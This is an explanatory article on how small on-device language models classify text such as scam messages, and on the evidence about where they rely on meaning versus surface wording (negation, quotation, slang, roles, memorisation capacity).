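# Small On-Device Language Models as Semantic Classifiers: Where They Are Reliable and Where They Fail

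## What small on-device language models are and how they classify text

A small language model is a language model compact enough to run on a consumer device such as a phone or laptop, including inside a web browser. Like larger models, it is trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers use small models to draft replies, summarise notifications and classify text, for example by deciding whether a message is a scam, whether a comment breaks a forum's rules, or which of a dozen requests a customer is making. When the model runs on the device, the text does not have to be sent to a company's server, and the app still works without a connection. It is less clear how much the resulting labels depend on a text's meaning and how much on its wording, and whether model size explains the difference.

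There is no agreed size range for "small" language models. In *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment*, a survey of 68 models, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) set the range at 100 million to 5 billion parameters. Some general descriptions go as high as 40 billion, which is far too large for a phone. Here, the term covers models with about 20 million to about 4 billion parameters, which includes the older, much smaller models that still do a good deal of text classification.

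### Parameters, layers and tokens

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Gemma 4, Google's current family of freely downloadable models, has about 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind. Each token becomes a vector, or row of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's vector based on other tokens, so "charge" gets different numbers in a sentence about a battery than in one about a credit card. After the last layer, the model scores every token on the list and converts the scores into probabilities for which token comes next.

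### Why devices force models to be small

The main constraint is memory. In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so 3 billion parameters take 6 GB. At 4 bits each, they take 1.5 GB. The phones Lu and colleagues used in their tests had 8 or 12 GB of working memory in total, which the model has to share with the operating system and every open app. Leaving the model in the phone's much larger storage does not normally help, because the parameters are needed again for every token the model produces and storage is too slow to supply them fast enough, as Apple explains in the June 2026 description of its own models.

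Running a model takes more memory than its parameters alone. For E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, Google gives 11.4 GB at 16 bits, 5.7 GB at 8 bits and 2.9 GB at 4 bits. The E stands for "effective". E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters but 5.1 billion in total, because each layer has its own table with a small vector for every token. The device only looks up entries in these tables, so they take a lot of memory but very little computing. Google's figures also include an extra 20 percent for other things that have to load. (5.1 billion × 2 bytes × 1.2 is 11.4 GB, counting a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes.) A special build for phones, with some layers at only 2 bits, needs 1.1 GB, or 0.84 GB for text alone. All of these figures exclude the extra memory that grows with the length of the text.

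Battery life and speed also matter. In its *Gemma 4* launch post, Google says it kept the models' footprint small to save memory and battery. Classification is less demanding than chat because the model reads a lot of text but writes almost none. According to Google's *Gemma 4* developer page, E2B on a Samsung S26 Ultra reads 557 tokens a second on the CPU and 3,808 on the GPU, but writes only about 50 a second on either. A message with its instructions might be 300 tokens long. Reading it would take about half a second on the CPU or under a tenth of a second on the GPU, and each token of the label would add a fiftieth of a second. These are Google's own measurements, and speeds may be lower in continuous use. On an older Meizu phone, Lu and colleagues saw heat slow a model down within the first ten tokens it wrote.

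### How makers produce a small model

The most direct method is to train a model with few parameters on far more text than its size seems to require. Under the Chinchilla law, a well-known rule of thumb, a model should get about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues found that recent small models were typically trained on more than 1.5 trillion tokens. The extreme case in their survey, Qwen2-0.5B, was trained on 12 trillion, or 24,000 per parameter. Developers accept the extra training because it happens once, whereas extra parameters add computation every time someone uses the model. Returns diminish, though, and above roughly a trillion tokens the quality of the text often mattered more than the amount.

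Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher computes probabilities for all possible next tokens, and training adjusts the student until its own probabilities come close to them. Suppose a training text reads "Your parcel is delayed". Ordinary training uses only the fact that "delayed" came next. The teacher's probabilities also show that "late" would have fitted almost as well and "purple" hardly at all, so the student learns more from each sentence. In a looser form of distillation that is convenient for classifiers, a large model labels many messages and the small model trains on those labels, including the incorrect ones.

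Quantization replaces each of a model's parameters with the nearest value on a coarse scale. Four bits allow 16 values. If the scale for a group of parameters runs from −0.40 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, a parameter of 0.237 becomes 0.25. The file then stores only a step number for each parameter and one description of the scale for the whole group. Developers can round a finished model, or they can simulate the rounding during training so that the parameters adjust to it. Google and Apple both use simulated rounding. Google says that models trained this way perform almost identically to the originals, but an average over many tests can hide a loss on a particular task.

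### The models in use in late 2026

Android's built-in model is Gemini Nano, which was on more than 140 million devices in April, according to Google (2026). Its newest version, Gemini Nano 4, has a Fast variant based on Gemma 4 E2B and a Full variant based on the larger E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). At the end of August, Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, found only seven phones that could run it on Google's list: four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung folding phones. The Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 have the previous version. An app that uses Gemini Nano to classify text therefore gets different models on different phones, so testing it on one doesn't show how it will behave on the rest.

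Apple's standard on-device model, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. The more powerful AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion. To stay within the device's memory limit, Apple keeps the full model in storage and loads only some of its parameters. The model selects these for each prompt and updates the selection occasionally, rather than at every token. A model that runs on a phone is therefore no longer necessarily small.

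Alibaba's Qwen models are free to download. In March, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, covered four small Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The 9-billion model is above the size range used here. The sizes below come from the makers' pages, including Qwen's page for the 4-billion model.

| Model | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3 billion effective, 5.1 billion in total | 35 |
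| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5 billion effective, 8 billion in total | 42 |
| Apple AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | – |
| Apple AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 32 |

E4B is slightly above the 4-billion-parameter cutoff by one count and well above it by the other, which suggests how loose such cutoffs are.

### Four ways to get a label

A language model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token. A developer has to choose how to turn these probabilities into a label, and the choice affects both the errors and what anyone can do about them.

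The simplest way to classify text with a small language model is to ask for a label in the prompt. Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* includes a sample prompt that describes a forum's rules against profanity, derogatory language and hate speech, and tells the model to return "true" for a comment that passes and "false" with a reason for one that does not. This method needs no additional training or labelled examples, and developers can change the categories by rewriting a sentence. However, the model outputs ordinary text. Unless the software restricts it to the allowed labels, it may write "This comment seems fine" or make up a category, and the app has to handle those responses. A one-word answer also doesn't show how close the decision was.

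A developer can instead compare the probabilities of the label tokens directly, without having the model generate text. The prompt ends where the label should begin, and the software looks up the model's scores for, say, "scam" and "safe", ignoring the other quarter of a million tokens. If the scores are 3 and 1, the share for "scam" is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. Each message gets a number between 0 and 1, so the developer can rank messages or flag only those above a chosen value. Lu and colleagues scored their benchmark questions similarly, by how probable each model made a given continuation. The method needs software that exposes the scores, and its results are sensitive to the choice of label words. A common word like "safe" may have an advantage over a rarer one like "fraudulent" regardless of the message. A label of several tokens also complicates the comparison, because its probability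 is the product of several numbers below 1.

With enough labelled examples, a developer can train a classification layer on top of the model. It replaces the part that scores the whole token list, and it outputs one score per label. In Qwen3.5-4B each token's vector has 2,560 numbers, so a layer for two labels needs 2 × 2,560 = 5,120 weights and two constants, a negligible addition to 4 billion parameters. Training usually adjusts some or all of the original parameters too. Most of the benefit and most of the risk come from this adjustment, because it fits the model to whatever separates the labels in the examples. The output is always one of the permitted labels, but adding a category requires new examples and another round of training.

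The last method leaves the model unchanged. The developer runs each labelled text through it, saves the vector from one of the layers, and trains a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, on the saved vectors. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers often call such a classifier a probe. It trains in seconds on a laptop, and if the vector comes from a middle layer, the device may be able to save time by skipping the later layers. A probe can sometimes recover the right label from a model's vectors even when the model writes the wrong one, so a poor result from prompting alone doesn't show that a small model can't draw a distinction.

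### Encoders and decoders

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are decoders, as are all the models in the survey by Lu and colleagues. A decoder reads from left to right, so the vector for each token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. This makes it suitable for writing, because the later words do not exist yet. An encoder reads the whole text at once, so each token's vector can draw on the tokens on both sides. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its standard version has about 110 million parameters.

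In the message "Your account is locked, click here. That's the text my gran got yesterday," the second sentence shows that the sender is reporting a threat, not making one. In an encoder, the vectors for "account is locked" can already reflect that second sentence. In a decoder, those vectors depend only on the text up to that point, so only the vectors of later tokens can reflect both sentences. Developers who attach a classification layer to a decoder therefore normally use the vector of the final token, the only one that can reflect the entire message. The order of a prompt matters for the same reason, because the model can use the instructions while processing the message only if the instructions come first.

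Encoders are not built to write free text, so developers mostly use them with a trained classification layer or a probe. They also tend to be far smaller than decoders, often with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, and most models at the lower end of the size range are encoders. Comparisons between "small" and "large" classifiers frequently compare an encoder trained for one task with a decoder given only a prompt, so size is just one of several differences between them.

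### Counting the errors

Suppose a phone receives 100 messages, 10 of them scams, and a classifier flags 17.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of scams that the classifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are scams, here 8 of 17, or 47 percent. The last two are easy to confuse because both depend on the same nine mistakes, but the false-positive rate is a share of harmless messages and precision is a share of flagged ones. A user who sees a warning cares about precision, and more than half of these warnings are wrong even though the classifier handles 90 percent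 of harmless messages correctly. If scams were rarer and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, precision would be lower.

Accuracy, the share of all messages that get the right label, is 89 percent in this example, below the 90 percent that a classifier would get by never flagging anything.

If the classifier produces a number instead of a label, the results also depend on the threshold, the value above which the app treats a message as a scam. If the table above used a threshold of 0.5, raising it to 0.8 might leave 6 scams and 2 harmless messages flagged. Precision would rise to 75 percent and the false-positive rate would fall to about 2 percent, but the detection rate would drop to 60 percent, because the app would miss four scams instead of two. Since the same model can produce both sets of results, a detection rate is of little use for judging a classifier without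 the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

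## Classifying by meaning and classifying by wording

Semantic classification means assigning a label by what a text means. A scam filter does this if it flags a message because the message would trick the reader into giving away a password. If it flags the message because words like "account" and "urgent" often appear in scams, it is relying on surface cues. These are words, phrases, formats or sentence patterns that often accompany a label without determining it. A filter that uses meaning and one that uses surface cues may agree on most messages, so researchers have to alter the text to tell them apart.

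### Two tests for one message

A classifier that goes by meaning should pass two tests. In the rewording test, it should keep the same label when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. In the contrast test, it should change the label when a small edit changes the meaning. Because both tests concern only behaviour, a model could pass them without understanding language the way people do, and it would still be good enough for a scam filter.

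The table shows one scam message and five variants of it.

| Version | Text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Your account is locked. Enter your password through this link today to unlock it." | Scam |
| Reworded | "We've put a hold on your account. To use it again, sign in through this link before midnight." | Scam |
| Negated | "Your account is not locked. Do not enter your password through any link." | Harmless |
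| Quoted as a warning | "If you get a text that says 'Your account is locked, enter your password', delete it." | Harmless |
| Sent by the real bank | "Your account is locked. Visit a branch with your passport to unlock it." | Harmless |
| Stretched over several days | Monday: "This is Priya from your bank. Did your new card arrive?" Wednesday: "Great, I'll finish the set-up on Friday." Friday: "Can you read me the code we've just sent?" | Scam |

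A crude filter that flags every message containing both "account" and "locked" gets only the original right. It misses the reworded message and the slow version, and it flags all three harmless ones. A better filter would have to handle "not", detect a quotation, and use the fact that banks ask people to visit a branch but don't ask for passwords by text. If the real bank sent exactly the same words as the scammer, even a filter that interpreted text perfectly couldn't separate the two messages without the sender's number or the address behind the link.

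Fairly capable models lose some accuracy on the rewording test. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that rewording multiple-choice science questions lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by 6 to 10 percentage points. Both models are larger than the usual on-device model. Qwen was more accurate on the original questions but about as sensitive to rewording as Mistral. Some reworded questions also turned a wrong answer into a right one, so more answers changed than the drop in accuracy suggests. Part of the drop may have occurred because rewording can make a question less clear.

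For the contrast test, researchers write contrast pairs, which are two texts with nearly the same wording but different correct labels. An early collection, PAWS (2019), has pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". HateCheck (2021) applied the idea to hate speech, for instance by pairing hateful posts with posts that quote and condemn them. XSTest (2023) applied it to chatbots that refuse harmless requests, with questions such as how to kill a process on a computer.

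### Why a high score proves little

Suppose a test set has 1,000 messages, and the surface cues point to the correct label in 950 of them and the wrong label in the other 50. A model that relies only on the cues scores 95 percent overall but 0 percent on those 50. A model that classifies by meaning but gets one message in twenty wrong, regardless of the cues, also scores 95 percent overall.

More generally, the score on this test set is 0.95a + 0.05b, where a is accuracy on messages with helpful cues and b is accuracy on messages with misleading ones. If b fell from 95 percent to 45 percent, the score would drop by only 2.5 points. Developers could easily mistake that drop for random variation, even though the model would be doing worse than random guessing on the misleading messages.

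Contrast pairs separate the two models much more clearly. A model that uses only the shared wording gives both texts in a pair the same label, so it always gets one right and one wrong. Its accuracy is 50 percent, but its consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both texts right, is zero. Many researchers therefore report consistency.

Trained classifiers can come close to this extreme. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes a sentiment classifier trained on reviews in which some actors' names appeared mainly with praise or mainly with criticism. When only 1 percent of the training reviews contained such a name, the classifier misclassified every review that paired the name with the opposite verdict. The names had a marked effect even at 0.1 percent, and also when an actor occasionally appeared in both positive and negative reviews.

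Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, found a milder version in ELECTRA-small, an encoder with about 14 million parameters. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model scored nearly 90 percent on the standard test and 75 percent on a contrast set. After training that included a small number of contrast examples, it scored nearly 90 percent on the contrast set as well. It may have learned to detect small changes in meaning, or the patterns typical of how people write contrast sets. Testing it on a new contrast set by different writers would help show which.

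### Topic

Some kinds of meaning are easier to identify from wording than others, and topic is the easiest. A message about a lost parcel and one about a locked account use different words, and rewording either message rarely removes all the words that distinguish it. These words nearly determine the label, so a model that relies mostly on them can classify topic well.

The closest recent comparison by size is *Linguistically Informed Graph Model and Semantic Contrastive Learning* (2026), which covers several kinds of short Korean text. Its specialised classifier has only 0.56 million parameters but was competitive overall with GPT-5.2 and with Qwen3-4B, which is about 7,000 times larger. The larger models did better on two sets of positive and negative reviews, scoring about 0.79 to 0.90. The paper attributes their lead to the fact that sentiment in these reviews depends heavily on surface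 cues, which large models have seen in great variety during training. A larger model can therefore classify text more accurately without understanding its meaning better.

### Negation

"I gave him the code and he didn't get in" and "I didn't give him the code and he got in" have almost the same words, but only one describes a customer who gave away a code. To tell them apart, a model has to detect the negation and identify its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to.

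The best evidence for models of on-device size is on negation. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) uses CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation. Each passage comes with edited versions. A paraphrase edit rewords the negation, a scope edit changes what it applies to, and an affirmative edit removes it. The paraphrase edit is a rewording test, while the scope and affirmative edits often change the correct answer, so they are contrast tests. The last three columns of the table show how often a model answered correctly for both the original and the edited version.

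| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Paraphrase edit | Scope edit | Affirmative edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 46.8% | 44.9% | 16.0% | about 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 54.1% | 51.4% | 26.8% | about 24% |
| RoBERTa-large with extra negation training | 355 million | 68.0% | 66.0% | 46.0% | about 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 48.6% | 52.3% | 17.7% | about 10% |
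| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 58.9% | 62.5% | 30.1% | about 28% |

The 1-billion-parameter Llama scores much higher on paraphrases than on the other edits, but a model can do well on paraphrases by never changing its answer. If it answered each version independently and got 48.6 percent right, it would get both versions right about 24 percent of the time (0.486 × 0.486). Its actual figure is far higher for paraphrases and lower for the other two edits, as one would expect from a model that tends to give the same answer whatever happens to the negation. The 3-billion-parameter model scores higher in every column but shows the same pattern. Passing the rewording test is therefore weak evidence that a model classifies by meaning unless it also passes the contrast test.

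Model size explains only part of the differences in the table. After extra training, RoBERTa-large beat the larger Llama model, which has about eight times as many parameters. In that training, Tan and Blanco gave the model one sentence at a time and had it predict whether the next sentence contained a negation such as "unable" or "careless". Only part of the gain is related to negation, because a control version with ordinary next-sentence training reached 63.9 percent. The two encoders also trained on CondaQA's own questions, whereas the Llama models received only a prompt. For a developer, choosing between training and prompting may matter more than choosing between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

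A misleading cue can cause a model to get nearly every answer wrong, as another of Tan and Blanco's tests shows. "She bought apples" implies "She bought fruit", but negation reverses the implication, so "She didn't buy fruit" implies "She didn't buy apples". A model that ignores the "not" gets such pairs backwards. After general training on sentence pairs, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large both scored 6 percent on NMoNLI, a test made up of such pairs. Encoders trained on examples from the test's own collection scored above 99 percent. They had clearly learned to use the "not", but such a narrow test doesn't show whether they could use it in a customer's message.

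Larger models also have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models changed their answers when a negation was added to questions they had answered correctly. For example, any city except Madrid is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Gemma 3 changed its answer in 39.1 percent of cases with 4 billion parameters, 47.4 percent with 12 billion and 62.6 percent with 27 billion. Among commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 percent.

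The trend within the Gemma family is clear, but differences between families can be as large. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in only 28.9 percent of cases on the four text-only sets, compared with an average of 39.1 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Truong and colleagues found the opposite trend in 2023. Larger models could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and only training them to follow instructions reduced the problem.

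Questions like the one about Spain are odd, and a person might take the "not" for a typing error, so the figures from Yoon and colleagues may overstate how often a classifier would miss a "not" in an ordinary message. A more worrying finding for classification is that the more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer after the negation. If classifiers behave the same way, they will miss negation most often in messages full of strong scam cues, which are likely to include warnings from a friend or a bank.

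A model can recognize a negation and still give a wrong answer because of the output format. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B ten worked examples and had it mark the scope of negations in sentences from reviews. It was right 76.0 percent of the time when it copied out the words in the scope, and 69.8 percent when it put brackets around them. It was right only 32.6 percent of the time when it had to give just the last word of the scope, compared with 56.9 percent for a simple baseline. It got no answers right when it had to write a row of zeros and ones. The sentences were the same each time, so the output format accounts for the whole difference.

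*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) reports a similar gap inside models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Some components processed negation correctly, but attention in the late layers pushed the output towards a simpler answer. When the researchers switched off that attention, accuracy improved greatly. Probes might therefore recover the right answer here too, though nobody seems to have confirmed this in models under 4 billion parameters.

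Some classifiers rely on an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that older embedding models averaged 33.32 percent on a test of negation and antonyms where guessing would give 33.33 percent. They tended to pick whichever sentence shared the most words with the original. Newer general-purpose models averaged 58.64 percent, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negating a sentence with making harmless changes to it. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, placed the negated sentence closer to the original than the harmlessly altered one. Such vectors lose most of the difference between a sentence and its negation before the classifier receives them.

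### Who did what to whom

"The bank asked the customer for a code" describes an ordinary security check or a scam, while "The customer asked the bank for a code" describes a request for help. The two sentences use the same words, so only the word order shows who is asking whom.

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares each of 94 simple sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that means the same ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that swaps the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models tested, the vector for the original sentence was closer to the vector for the swapped version than to the one for the passive version. This was true of both the small models, BERT and GPT-2 Small (110 and 117 million parameters), and the larger ones, Llama 2 and Persimmon (7 and 8 billion).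 People who rated the same pairs judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more alike.

In a second experiment with more varied sentences, the researchers found little information about the roles in the models' vectors, but some of BERT's attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate words to one another, did distinguish them. These models had been trained only to predict words. A classifier trained on examples where roles decide the label might learn to use those heads, but one that compares whole-sentence vectors probably would not.

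Even tiny models can learn something about roles. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) covers four models with 0.4 to 57 million parameters, not counting their word tables. Probes for identifying roles scored 12 to 19 points higher on trained models than on untrained ones with the same design, measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines detection rate and precision. This finding need not conflict with the results from Denning and colleagues, who deliberately chose sentences in which either person could plausibly have filled either role. In ordinary text, plausibility often indicates the roles, as when a doctor treats a patient.

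Neither study includes a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the size of most generative models on phones. No recent study seems to compare models in that range on sentences where plausibility doesn't help.

### Quotation, irony and implication

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A scammer uses the sentence "Your account is locked", while a daughter who quotes it to warn her father only mentions it. The distinction also matters in content moderation, when someone repeats an insult to object to it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that models which miss the distinction wrongly flag such replies, and that teaching them the distinction reduces these errors. The paper also cites a 2018 study that found quoted insults among the false alarms of toxic-comment filters.

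Quotation is harder to handle than simple negation because the words that show a message is being quoted can be far from the suspicious ones and can take many forms. "Delete it if you see this" and "is this real?" both turn a scam message into a mention of one, but they share no words that a filter could look for. There seems to be no comparison from 2025 or 2026 of how well models of different sizes handle quotation, either below 4 billion parameters or above. This is a serious gap because people who report or discuss scams are the most likely to quote them.

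The label for an ironic or indirect message depends on something the writer does not say. "Lovely, my bank now texts me from a mobile number in another country" contains praise and no accusation, but most readers would understand that the writer suspects a scam. *Position* (2025), a paper on embedding models, argues that these models capture mainly surface meaning because their developers neither train nor test them for implied meaning. If so, a bigger model would not necessarily help without different training data.

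The evidence on model size is better for one narrow type of implication. "He wouldn't lend me ten pounds, let alone a hundred" implies that a hundred was even less likely. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), a few models with as few as 400 million parameters scored at least 90 percent on both the form and the meaning of such phrases. Larger models generally did better on meaning, but models of similar size varied a lot. However, "let alone" explicitly signals the implication, and irony often has no such signal. There seems to be no comparison of irony detection by model size that includes models under 4 billion parameters.

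### Slang and shifted senses

Slang gives familiar words new meanings. "Salty" can describe soup or a resentful friend, and a "germ" can be a microbe or an unpleasant person. If a model's training data is mostly older or more formal text, the slang sense may be too rare to have much influence, and the model may apply only the standard sense.

Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *The BD-LSC Dataset*, tested this with ten words that have both slang and standard senses. Annotators read more than 12,000 passages written between 1980 and 2020 and marked which sense the word had in each. The earlier passages came from a collection of American books, magazines and newspapers, and the later ones came from Twitter. Because real examples of the rare senses were hard to find, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate 750 training examples for each sense.

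The simplest classifiers used only counts of short sequences of words and characters, with no other representation of meaning. Others were probes on vectors from DistilBERT, a compact encoder. The table gives the results for the Twitter passages. Macro-F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, averages F1 over all senses, so a rare slang sense counts as much as a common one.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
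|---|---|---|
| Counts of words and characters | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| DistilBERT vectors with a separate classifier | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| BERT-large, trained for the task | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompt only | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, prompt with examples | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The word-counting method also beat the DistilBERT vectors on the two earlier periods, with accuracies of 0.66 and 0.68 against DistilBERT's 0.33 and 0.39. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro suggest that DistilBERT's vectors mix a word's sense with its surroundings, which makes the senses harder to separate. How the model is used probably matters too, since BERT-large did far better when the researchers trained the whole model for the task. These results are a reason to compare a small encoder's vectors with a simpler method before relying on them.

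In some cases, word counting was right where at least one of the best models in the study was wrong. In a sentence about villagers who set traps for a rodent that was stealing their food, it correctly chose the animal meaning, while BERT-large and GPT-4o chose the insult. In "Stop inviting that germ to every party", it correctly chose the insult, while GPT-4o chose the microbe. In a tweet about a friend who was "salty at first" but turned out to be joking, word counting and BERT-large correctly chose the slang meaning, while GPT-4o chose the taste.

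Nearby words may have been enough in these cases. "Traps" and "food" point to an animal, and "party" points away from microbes. But relying on nearby words failed elsewhere, as when the word-counting model classified a character called Brownie, who crept along a hallway, as food. It also classified a musician who "eats up" every opportunity as having a meal. These cases come from samples of 100 errors from each model, so they show that a simple method can beat a powerful one, but not how often.

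GPT-4o has the highest accuracy, mostly because it gets the common senses right, but BERT-large has a clearly higher macro-F1 on the Twitter passages. Its 0.66 is the highest macro-F1 of any system in any period. Every system in the study was weak on the rare senses, which matter most for a filter that has to catch new slang for drugs or scams.

The study didn't test small generative models such as Gemma or Qwen, so it doesn't show how well prompting one would work on a phone. For slang and shifted senses, the evidence on models under 4 billion parameters therefore comes from encoders. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current large models may do better.

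### Meaning that depends on world knowledge

Anyone who knows that tax offices don't take gift cards can tell that "The tax office accepts payment in gift cards" is a sign of a scam, while "The tax office accepts payment by bank transfer" is normal. A model can parse the gift card sentence correctly and still give it the wrong label. It may also have learned that "gift card" often appears in scams, in which case it will label the sentence correctly but also flag a harmless birthday greeting that mentions a gift card.

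The slang study gives the example "Chronic has been on repeat ever since I got tickets yesterday", where "Chronic" refers to an album by Dr. Dre. "On repeat" and "tickets" suggest music, but the reader also needs to know that the album exists. BERT-large chose the medical sense. GPT-4o took "Chronic" to mean cannabis in a similar tweet, even though that tweet had the rapper's name as a hashtag.

Yoon and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on the effect of model size. On the original questions, before they added negations, Gemma 3 answered 32.6 percent correctly with 4 billion parameters, 41.9 percent with 12 billion and 44.8 percent with 27 billion. The two commercial models got slightly more than half right. These averages mix factual questions with reasoning about invented worlds and questions about images, so they don't measure factual knowledge alone. No study seems to directly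 compare model sizes below 4 billion parameters on classification where the label depends on a fact outside the text.

### Meaning spread over a conversation

In the scam that takes several days, none of the three messages is proof of a scam on its own. Banks do ask whether a new card has arrived. "Can you read me the code we've just sent?" is more suspicious, but a shop's delivery driver might ask the same thing at the door. The evidence is the sequence in which a stranger claims to be from the bank, builds some trust, and then asks for a code that the bank would never request.

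A classifier that processes one message at a time cannot detect this, whatever its size. The app has to give it the earlier messages too, which takes more memory and time on a phone. The model then has to identify who is speaking, connect Monday's claim with Friday's request, and ignore the small talk in between.

The available evidence comes from much shorter texts. In the slang study, failures to connect distant parts of a passage accounted for 15 percent of the sampled errors for word counting, 14 percent for BERT-large and 13 percent for GPT-4o. These are shares of each model's errors, not error rates, but they suggest that large models still have this problem. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* reports that, for one embedding model on one dataset, the effects of negation and of harmless changes overlapped almost completely, and predicts that the problem will get worse as sentences get longer.

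No comparison of models by size from 2025 or 2026 seems to test small models on pairs of whole conversations with nearly the same wording but different correct labels. Such a pair would be easy to write, and most of the words could be identical. In one conversation, a customer calls the number on the back of her card on Monday, and the bank's employee asks for a reference number on Friday. In the other, a stranger calls her on Monday and asks for a security code on Friday.

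## What limited capacity leaves out

A small model can fail to tell the real bank's conversation from the scammer's because its parameters store a limited number of facts, its layers allow a limited number of steps before it gives a label, and it may make poor use of definitions and examples in its prompt.

### How many facts the parameters can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit is enough to identify which of two equally likely options is correct, so a birth city picked at random from 200 cities carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used random facts because a model can't guess them. They invented millions of people, gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun (47.6 bits per person), and trained language models on short biographies stating these facts.

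They then checked how much probability each model gave to the right answers. If a model gives the right city a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. The capacity per parameter follows from adding this up over all the people:

capacity = (bits in all the facts − bits still uncertain) / number of parameters

A model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits has a capacity of 2.2 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models reached at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. After training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use their stored facts to answer questions about the other half, though models that were already full lost some accuracy.

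In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens, each picked at random from a list of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string carried 704. Seeing one string doesn't help a model predict another, so a model could only do better than chance by memorising. As the number of strings grew, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings.

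Morris and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their average over 16 model shapes was slightly lower, at 3.51, and individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. These figures are for 16-bit parameters. With 32-bit parameters the average was 3.83, so doubling the memory increased capacity by only 9 percent.

The two estimates differ at least partly because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, but their models also had to learn the English sentences around them, with up to 50 wordings for each kind of fact. Morris and colleagues used random strings, which have no wording apart from their content, so their estimate counts everything the model stores. Repetition also differed. Morris and colleagues showed their models about 2 billion strings in total, so each string in a set of a million came up about 2,000 times. Neither study tested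 which difference matters most. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with random labels, so none of these figures holds for every kind of material.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter is more useful for a classifier, because a classifier has to use facts rather than recite strings. At that rate, a model with 3 billion parameters would store 6 billion bits, or 750 MB. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

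| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total for 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 750 MB |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 375 MB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | about 260 MB |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 1,350 MB |

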